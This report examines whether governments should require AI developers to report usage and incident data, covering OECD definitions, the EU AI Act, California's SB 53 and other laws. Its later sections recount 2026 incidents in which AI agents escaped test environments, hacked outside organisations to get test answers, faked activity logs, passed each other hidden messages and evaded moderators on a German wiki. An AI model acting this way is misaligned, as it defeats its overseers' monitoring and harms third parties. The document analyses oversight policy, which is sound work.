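# Should AI developers be required to share usage and incident data?

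## What information is at issue, and why would governments want it?

Post-market monitoring means collecting and analysing information on how a product performs, and what harm it does, after release. Regulators of medicines depend on it because a trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in fifty thousand. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems also monitor their products in use. They can count their users, see what tasks people use the systems for, and learn of many of the failures. Governments mostly see what the companies choose to tell them. Whether the law should oblige AI developers to share more depends in part on which information is at issue.

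Testing before release misses more in AI systems than in most other products. People use a general-purpose model, which can draft a court filing or a recipe, in ways its developer never tried. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds that a system may perform differently once someone connects it to another tool, such as a web browser, and that nobody can reliably predict how two AI systems will interact.

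### Who holds the data

Usage data describe who uses an AI system, how much, in which sectors and for what tasks, usually in aggregate. One example is the share of a model's requests that comes from law firms. Incident data describe particular events in which a system caused harm or nearly did, including causes and remedies, such as an account of how a model invented a legal precedent that a lawyer then cited in court.

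*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists items that a government could start by requesting. The table shows some of them.

| Item | Who is likely to have it | Use to a government | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users, volume of requests | Model hosts | Seeing which applications are spreading | Coarse; a survey may do as well |
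| Requests by industry | Model hosts | Spotting over-reliance in a critical sector | May show rivals where the market has gaps |
| Intended task, such as screening CVs | Makers of applications | Deciding which uses need attention first | Commercially sensitive |
| Anonymised chat logs, with consent | Makers of applications | Research on failed safeguards | Privacy; people who consent may not be typical |
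| Refused requests, closed accounts | Whoever runs the safeguards | Measuring misuse | Tempts companies to detect less of it |
| Incident reports | Whoever observes the harm | Preventing repeats | Cost; hard to say what counts |

The second column has so many entries because several companies may stand between a model and the person using it. A developer trains the model, a host runs it on servers, and an application maker builds the product that people open. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. The French company Mistral, on the other hand, developed a model called Mistral Large that Microsoft hosts on its cloud. The language-learning application Duolingo Max runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo receives the learners' data and OpenAI, as host, processes them too. Customers often expect a host to respect their privacy, though it may still analyse the traffic anonymously for safety or commercial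 reasons. (EU law has its own vocabulary: the provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.)

Usage is even harder to track with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. When a business runs such a model on rented servers, the cloud company still sees some of the activity. But Stein and colleagues note that when people run it on their own machines, the hosts are small and scattered, so usage data is difficult to collect at scale.

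Incident data are more scattered. Suppose a recruiter's software marks down an applicant because of her name. She may never learn that AI was involved. The recruiter sees only a shortlist, and the developer sees at most one unremarkable request among millions. If only developers had to report incidents, governments would learn about failures visible in developers' own records but miss many like this one.

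### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, provides definitions for use across countries that distinguish actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. This includes harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

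The OECD classes a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a hazard. When a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose, the error is an incident if the patient falls ill and a near miss if a nurse notices in time. A law that required reports of "incidents" in the OECD's sense would cover only the first, even though the software has the same fault in both cases.

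The definition is also very wide, covering psychological harm, damage to reputation and even breaches of copyright in training a model. Perset and Aranda therefore add a narrower class of serious AI incidents, such as deaths and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and leave each jurisdiction to judge what is serious. Legislators have set their own definitions. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to authorities. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which the state laws identify by the computing power used to train them.

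A common definition does not settle what a report should contain. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drew 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, kept 29 and made seven of those mandatory. Their framework suits both compulsory and voluntary schemes, and they want anyone to be able to file a report. They accept that governments may need to ask for more from those with privileged access, such as details of causes and mitigations, which only insiders can supply. At the time, the OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor took its cases from news outlets, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks databases built on media reports probably capture a small fraction of all incidents.

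### Why usage and incident data belong together

Take two invented products. In one year the first has forty incidents and the second has ten, so the first looks worse. But people used the first for 400 million sessions and the second for only 10 million:

- first product: 40 ÷ 400 million = 0.1 incidents per million sessions
- second product: 10 ÷ 10 million = 1 incident per million sessions

The product with a quarter of the reports is ten times as risky per session. Nobody could discover this from incident data alone.

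The rate is still no more accurate than the incident count. If the first company reported only one in ten of its incidents and the second reported all of its own, the first product's true total would be 400 and the two products' true rates would be equal. A session is also a crude unit, because a two-line question and an AI agent working overnight in a firm's accounts each count as one.

Incident counts are hard to interpret without usage data. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* cites a rise of almost 50% in the OECD's incident count between April and October as a sign that incidents are surging. Perhaps they were, but if AI use doubled over the same months, incidents per use fell by about a quarter. Some of the rise may also reflect journalists' interest in AI incidents.

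Stein and colleagues call for "interconnected" monitoring, which would trace harms to particular uses and link the findings to particular safeguards, as well as measuring rates. Usage data might show, for example, that a few systems screen CVs for many employers. A report of one biased rejection would then point to a fault that could affect the same applicants at other companies.

### The case for telling governments

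*Keeping an eye on AI* (July 2023), by Elliot Jones, made an early case for governments to collect data on AI. It was published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation, and is much milder than the institute's later work might suggest. Jones compared such data to inflation statistics. Governments collect thousands of prices because they cannot run economic policy without them, but the UK had nothing comparable for AI. Jones argued that relying on what companies volunteer lets commercial interests shape what ministers know. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, its hardware and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Jones allowed that a company may have good reasons for such secrecy, but objected to the company alone making that decision.

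Jones's remedy was standardised, mandated disclosure of certain facts, such as the computing power that goes into a model and the size and origin of its training data. Most of these concern how developers build a model, so they are neither usage data nor incident data. Incident reporting appears separately, as one of eight tools for regulators, alongside audits, whistleblower protections and others. Jones lists under-reporting among its weaknesses, since companies may fear penalties or damage to their reputation. (One possible answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report promptly and candidly from some or all penalties.)

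Two further suggestions were closer to a reporting regime. One was a national public repository of AI harms, including incidents that existing regulators know about but the public may not. The other was a central body in direct contact with the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on, so that these developers would not get overlapping requests from a dozen regulators.

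For sensitive information, Jones would try voluntary sharing first, with regulators offering guidance in return for early warning. If developers did not share the information, a statutory duty could follow for systems above some threshold of risk. Jones left open which powers the government would need and whether voluntary disclosure might be enough.

To support the repository, Jones cites a survey in which 96% of 51 experts agreed that leading AI labs should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report the survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work). They chose organisations, then individuals within them, for their expertise and willingness to take part, rather than at random. They invited 92 people and 51 responded,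 about half of them from AI labs. They concede that their list probably favoured experts they already knew.

The statement was that labs should report accidents and near misses "to appropriate state actors and other AGI labs". Forty-nine people agreed, one disagreed and one did not know. Since only two respondents did not agree, at least 23 of the 25 from AI labs did. Agreement was high throughout the survey, averaging 85% across fifty proposals, although it dropped to 73% for notifying a state actor before releasing a powerful model. Almost all the respondents accepted the principle of reporting in 2023, but the statement did not mention a law, so the survey does not show whether they would have supported one with deadlines and fines.

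A year later, in June 2024, Stein and Dunlop made a firmer call in a piece for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They put "compelling post-deployment monitoring and reporting" first on their list of tasks for governments, partly because AI companies had declined to commit to voluntary sharing with public bodies and had only partly met civil society's demands for transparency. The institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, followed in July. It recommends post-market monitoring and requirements to disclose failures and key incidents, as layers of defence behind model testing. It also says governments "cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies", but that sentence is about access to models for testing, not incident reporting.

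These works are not independent, since Connor Dunlop contributed to the 2023 report and co-wrote both *Safe beyond sale* and the paper with Stein and Bernardi. That paper, from October 2024, proposes the more gradual approach of the two. Governments would begin cheaply, by gathering evidence of harm from public sources, and consider compulsory reports of major incidents later. The paper also notes that under voluntary schemes, the companies on the best terms with a government may supply the most information, which skews what the government learns.

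Another British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, turned the general argument into a plan for one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, published shortly before the general election of July 2024, observed that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but the department had no central, up-to-date picture of them. Shaffer Shane argued that existing regulators would collect some reports but were unlikely to capture the novel harms of the most capable models. The proposed regime would monitor how AI goes wrong in practice, coordinate the response to major incidents and investigate their causes, and pick up early warnings of larger harms.

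The department itself was to run it, starting with a system for reporting failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits. It would then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps lay, and build a team to investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. None of these first steps puts a duty on companies. The Centre returned to the subject in September 2025 with a report on the UK's readiness for AI security emergencies, including attacks by malicious actors and disruption to critical infrastructure. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises that report.

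### The surveillance objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a duty to pass usage data to the state could become a way for the state to read those conversations. Stein and Dunlop raise this objection to their own proposal. They write that government scanning of private chats would limit political freedom, especially where politics is turning authoritarian, and they compare the extreme case to the much-criticised plans for scanning WhatsApp messages on people's phones. Some companies already scan chats to find and expel state-backed hackers, so the technology exists.

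They reply that governments mostly need data other than conversations. Britain's Office for National Statistics uses anonymised payment data from card companies to follow the economy, without officials having to look at any individual's purchases. Where researchers need more detail, some methods let them analyse data on a company's server without seeing the records. Governments could also limit usage monitoring to high-risk industries and businesses that deploy autonomous agents, and leave ordinary users alone.

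This seems a sufficient answer for counts of requests by sector or task, but it works less well for incidents. Shaffer Shane's reasons for a reporting regime include the case of a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his life in 2023. Somebody has to read the conversation to learn why the system did that, and a rule limited to business uses would not cover it. The law could let the company keep the record and report only its findings, but the government would then again have to take the company's word for what happened.

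## What must developers report now, and did the rules catch the incidents of 2026?

The EU, China and three US states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report some incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI models under test broke into other organisations' systems, and the rules worked poorly. Californian officials concluded that the best-known break-in fell below their reporting threshold. EU officials received notice of it, but EU law might not require developers to report similar break-ins in future.

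### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are used in sensitive fields such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and exam marking. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 72 requires the providers of these systems to carry out post-market monitoring, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, and check that the system still complies with the Act. Some of the data may come from deployers. Where relevant, the provider must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems.

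The authorities do not routinely receive any of this data. The plan is part of the system's technical documentation, which a regulator can demand to see. A regulator could therefore find out how the maker of a CV-screening tool intends to watch for bias, but would not get a monthly count of the applicants the tool had marked down.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national product-safety regulator, of the country where the incident happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

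- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that is widespread across the EU. A provider that lacks some facts may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. The regulator has seven days to act.

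The definition leaves out near misses but includes unlawful discrimination by recruitment software. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the provider or the employer notices the discrimination.

### When those duties begin

Published dates for Article 73 conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, part of an online edition of the Act, gives the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It kept the August date for Articles 72 and 73 but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, the most natural reading is that they already apply formally but will have no practical effect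 until those later dates. The Omnibus's recitals, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up authorities.

Even then, many systems will be exempt, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. A CV-screening product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 73 for as long as its design stays the same, and its maker could keep selling new copies. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

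The Omnibus kept the monitoring plan but dropped the binding template that the original Act required the Commission to impose by February 2026. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The recitals present this as flexibility for providers. It will also make companies' plans harder to compare.

Guidance on incident reports is late too. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the European Commission didn't issue a draft, with practical examples and a reporting form, until that September. It took comments until 7 November and does not seem to have published a final version. The draft, which an Italian banking-law site posted as *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

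### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This duty has applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

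Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets the specific deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI signed in 2025. Like Article 73, the code allows two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. It adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents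 involving general-purpose AI models*.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code, unlike the Act, mentions near misses. Signatories must draw on them when identifying risks. A near miss may also require a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, but it does not require an incident report.

The European Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes and* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now ask for technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for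 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

### Three American states with one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The term covers four kinds of event:

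- **Unauthorised access:** someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a "catastrophic risk" comes to pass. This means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
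- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers there will generally have 72 hours to report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

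An incident report in California only has to include the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena write that a government reading such a report about a model that had escaped a test would still not know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the model had, how long the developer took to notice, or whether similar events had happened before.

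California requires the largest developers to regularly send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from unreleased models they use internally. These summaries give the company's judgement of possible harms and don't have to report actual incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach under both systems

In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets, to get the test answers. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

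Since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, only the deception category could apply in the American states. Arnold and Llerena first examine the element of whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls. The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

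Evidence on that point emerged in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research organisation METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers rely on these logs to see what their agents have done, so this element now looks much easier to satisfy.

The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. The breach took place during an evaluation, but that evaluation measured skill at a specific cyber task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not designed it to provoke deception, let alone an attack on a real company.

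The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in what models can do, and Arnold and Llerena think this breach was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But SB 53 includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight in the conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face breach was such an attack. The developer would still have to judge that such an attack had become materially more likely to reach the scale the law requires.

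California officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later defended the narrow rule, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair point about ordinary crimes such as a payroll hack, from which an AI safety office would learn little, but in this case the company's own models were the attackers.

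Snow also gave his answer about two weeks before METR published its findings on the secret messages and faked logs. A developer has to establish deception and heightened risk before it must report, but Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting is meant to produce that kind of information. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed later. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

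In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act. The code of practice gave OpenAI a clear reason to notify, because it lists cyberattacks among the events that signatories must report. Hennis notes that, under the code's express terms, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act's own definition gives a weaker basis for reporting, because nobody died and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. The case would rest on serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Fear of a fine can hardly have been decisive, because the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its powers began (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

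Bastians and Herbosch also warn that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable, and the Act's wording gives grounds for that worry. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase fits a planned trial with real users better than an unplanned escape from a closed environment. If every model involved were unreleased, a developer could argue that the whole event was exempt. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. In act legal's reading, the code's duties cover a model's whole life, but a company can decline to sign the code.

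A reporting duty that begins when a product reaches the market is poorly suited to frontier models. Arnold and Llerena note that developers will often run more capable models internally than the public can use, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and the Hugging Face breach happened under those conditions. California's law covers unreleased models, but its thresholds are so high that the breach did not meet them.

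Notification also didn't give the EU enough information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. By then OpenAI had also filed a report about its agents' takeover of a German wiki, though Hennis doubts the Act required it to.

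### China

China collects much of its information before a service launches. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company must describe its training data, the keywords it blocks and how the model answers sets of test questions. The state mainly learns from this whether the model will produce forbidden content. After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. It must also report customers who use the service to break the law.

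China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines than the EU or California. Most network operators must report a serious enough incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. They must then give a fuller account of causes and lessons within 30 days of the end of the response. These rules cover computer networks in general, so if a Chinese developer's model broke into another Chinese company, the state would probably hear from the victim. The victim could describe the damage and the point of entry, but would know little about why the model had attacked.

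### Does any law compel usage data?

None of these laws makes developers regularly send usage data to a government. The AI Office can demand information from a provider, and the Commission can fine one that refuses, but these powers are meant for checking compliance with the Act, not compiling statistics.

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, comes a little closer. From 1 July 2027, their operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. The state will not receive the number of users or conversations, so it cannot calculate a referral rate.

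The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. Services that the European Commission designates as very large, which must have at least 45 million users, also have to give regulators and approved researchers access to data on request. The Digital Omnibus puts the Commission in charge of supervising AI systems under the AI Act if they qualify as services of this size or are built into one. But a model that a hospital or law firm reaches through its own software is neither a platform nor a search engine, so the Digital Services Act doesn't require its developer to report how many hospitals or law firms depend on it.

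## How much do developers share when no law compels them?

AI companies publish a fair amount about how people use their products, but they choose what to report, and outsiders can check very little of it. In 2026, companies voluntarily disclosed some break-ins by their models, but others became public only after researchers or journalists had found them.

### The case for voluntary sharing

Many defenders of voluntary sharing want governments to know more but think a legal duty is a poor way to achieve this. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that leading labs give a small British government team reports on their largest training runs, covering the computing power used and the results of safety tests. They feared that a mandate might reduce the amount and quality of the information companies shared. Even under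 a voluntary scheme, a company might run fewer tests if the results could be held against it, so Mulani and Whittlestone wanted assurances about how officials would use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability.

Incident reports raise the same problem. A candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such a report would be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. A company lawyer who must approve a compulsory report therefore has good reason to cut it to the legal minimum.

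Voluntary schemes can also move fast. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework on 5 September 2026 and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* eleven days later, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. The European Commission does not seem to have finalised its guidance on high-risk incidents, more than a year after its deadline. But OpenAI made its promise the day after Reuters exposed an incident the company had kept quiet, so embarrassment probably made it act faster.

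Voluntary definitions are easier to change than legal ones. In October 2026, three US federal agencies issued voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer notes that the guidance counts these incidents even if they affect no one outside the company, and that it also covers near misses. California's year-old law, by contrast, generally covers an incident only if someone is hurt.

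Companies also worry about secrets. Three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) warned in a joint letter on California's SB 53 that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk assessments that developers would have to send the state (reproduced in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In support they quoted an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, but the group was only advising care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities in that passage. The same group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily.

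The industry would also rather have one federal rule than a patchwork of state ones. Even Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that such rules would be better made at the federal level. State rules on incident reporting still vary little, since California, New York and Illinois share a definition and differ mainly in their deadlines.

Anthropic also makes a good argument in its letter against relying on goodwill. The company already published much of what SB 53 would require, but it warned that without a law, labs with increasingly powerful models might scale back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

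### What the companies opposed

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report incidents, but reporting was a side issue in the fight over the bill. It would also have required outside audits and a way to shut down a dangerous model, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat offences. OpenAI and other large companies argued that the bill would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of what people used them for.

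SB 53 dropped most of those requirements but kept disclosure, which made the industry's objections to reporting easier to see. The three associations complained that the 15-day deadline left no flexibility for a developer still investigating, that quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments were unnecessary, and that a paperwork error could cost $1 million. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. The complaint about the deadline is weak, because the bill let developers amend a report when they learned more. Their other objections, which had little to do with incidents, were that the bill was too lenient with small developers of risky models, overlooked companies that modify other people's models, and rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry.

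The bill's backers narrowed it before the final vote to meet opponents' concerns. They removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some categories of critical safety incident to cases that result in harm, so a loss of control that hurts nobody falls outside the law unless it meets the difficult test for deception.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, carried fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. One of its fiercest opponents, a campaign group with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it was part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow innovation. OpenAI did not support California's SB 53 until Governor Newsom had signed it, but has since backed the New York and Illinois laws.

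On 21 August 2026, weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, which developers would have to monitor for serious incidents. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request but called the company's account of having supported SB 53 "a little funny". Business Insider's Pranav Dixit offered a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI gets to advertise how well its unreleased models can hack and then take credit for restraining them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, recalled that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

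The wording of OpenAI's request is more troubling than the motive. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face breach but not what OpenAI's agents had done that spring to a German wiki that anyone could edit. Some OpenAI officials probably knew about the wiki by the time of the request.

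### Usage data on the companies' terms

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a large study that Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues released in September 2025, used a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. They removed personal details automatically, then had a language model label one message from each conversation by topic, purpose and whether it concerned work. No researcher read the messages. To check the labels, the team ran the same classifiers on a public set of chatbot conversations and compared the results with human judgements. Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

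The study is careful and protects users' privacy well, but nobody outside OpenAI can draw a second sample or run a different classifier on the same messages. It also left out business accounts and customers who reach the models through their own software.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, comes closer to what a government statistician would want. Anthropic uses an automated system to group conversations with its Claude models and match them to the US Labor Department's list of occupational tasks. Staff don't see the text of the conversations. In the first edition, computing and mathematical work made up about 37% of the conversations. Later editions also cover traffic from business customers. Anthropic publishes the aggregated data, so economists can reanalyse the totals, but they have to trust Anthropic's classification of the conversations.

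Companies also publish some figures on distress and misuse. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The figure depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, and a rival that publishes no such number isn't necessarily safer.

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly describe accounts they have closed for fraud, hacking or propaganda. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same intruders.

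The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, found that no developer gave significant information about its model's effects after release, such as the number of users or the industries affected. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Usage and impact were still among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power. The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies in 2025, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but there is little sign that companies are becoming more open about usage.

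### Who brought the incidents of 2026 to light

The table draws on *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 2026) and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), as well as Hoefer and The Next Web.

| Incident | Who revealed it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
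| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | The attack went undetected for over a week |
| Anthropic and Meta models break into outside systems during tests | The companies | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, from May | Outside researchers, through Reuters | September; OpenAI had known for weeks |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, to the government | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
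| Google's Gemini hacks three companies in an outside lab's test | Google, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked | Nearly two months later |
| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | October, after discovery in late September |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip, July | Anthropic | October, after discovery in late September |

Companies came forward in most of these cases, and critics of voluntary disclosure should give them credit for it. But the table can't include incidents that a company kept quiet and nobody else noticed, so it probably makes companies look more open than they are.

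OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, into a message board where they swapped ways to cheat on tasks, evade restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. The activity nearly stayed hidden, but in late August Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety non-profit, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits on the site while searching the internet for unauthorised agents.

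Sources told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at such behaviour but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged any investigation. It confirmed the incident the day after the story appeared. The European Commission later acknowledged receiving an incident report but would not give its date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI filed the report before or after Reuters published its story.

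In the Australian case, OpenAI finished an internal investigation before writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This counts against the trade associations' complaint about deadlines that expire before all the facts are known, because a government can act on an incomplete report.

A reporting deadline would have helped the Philadelphia police less, because deadlines usually run from discovery and Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent the tip. Faster reporting in that case would have required better monitoring.

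### The limits of the outside investigation

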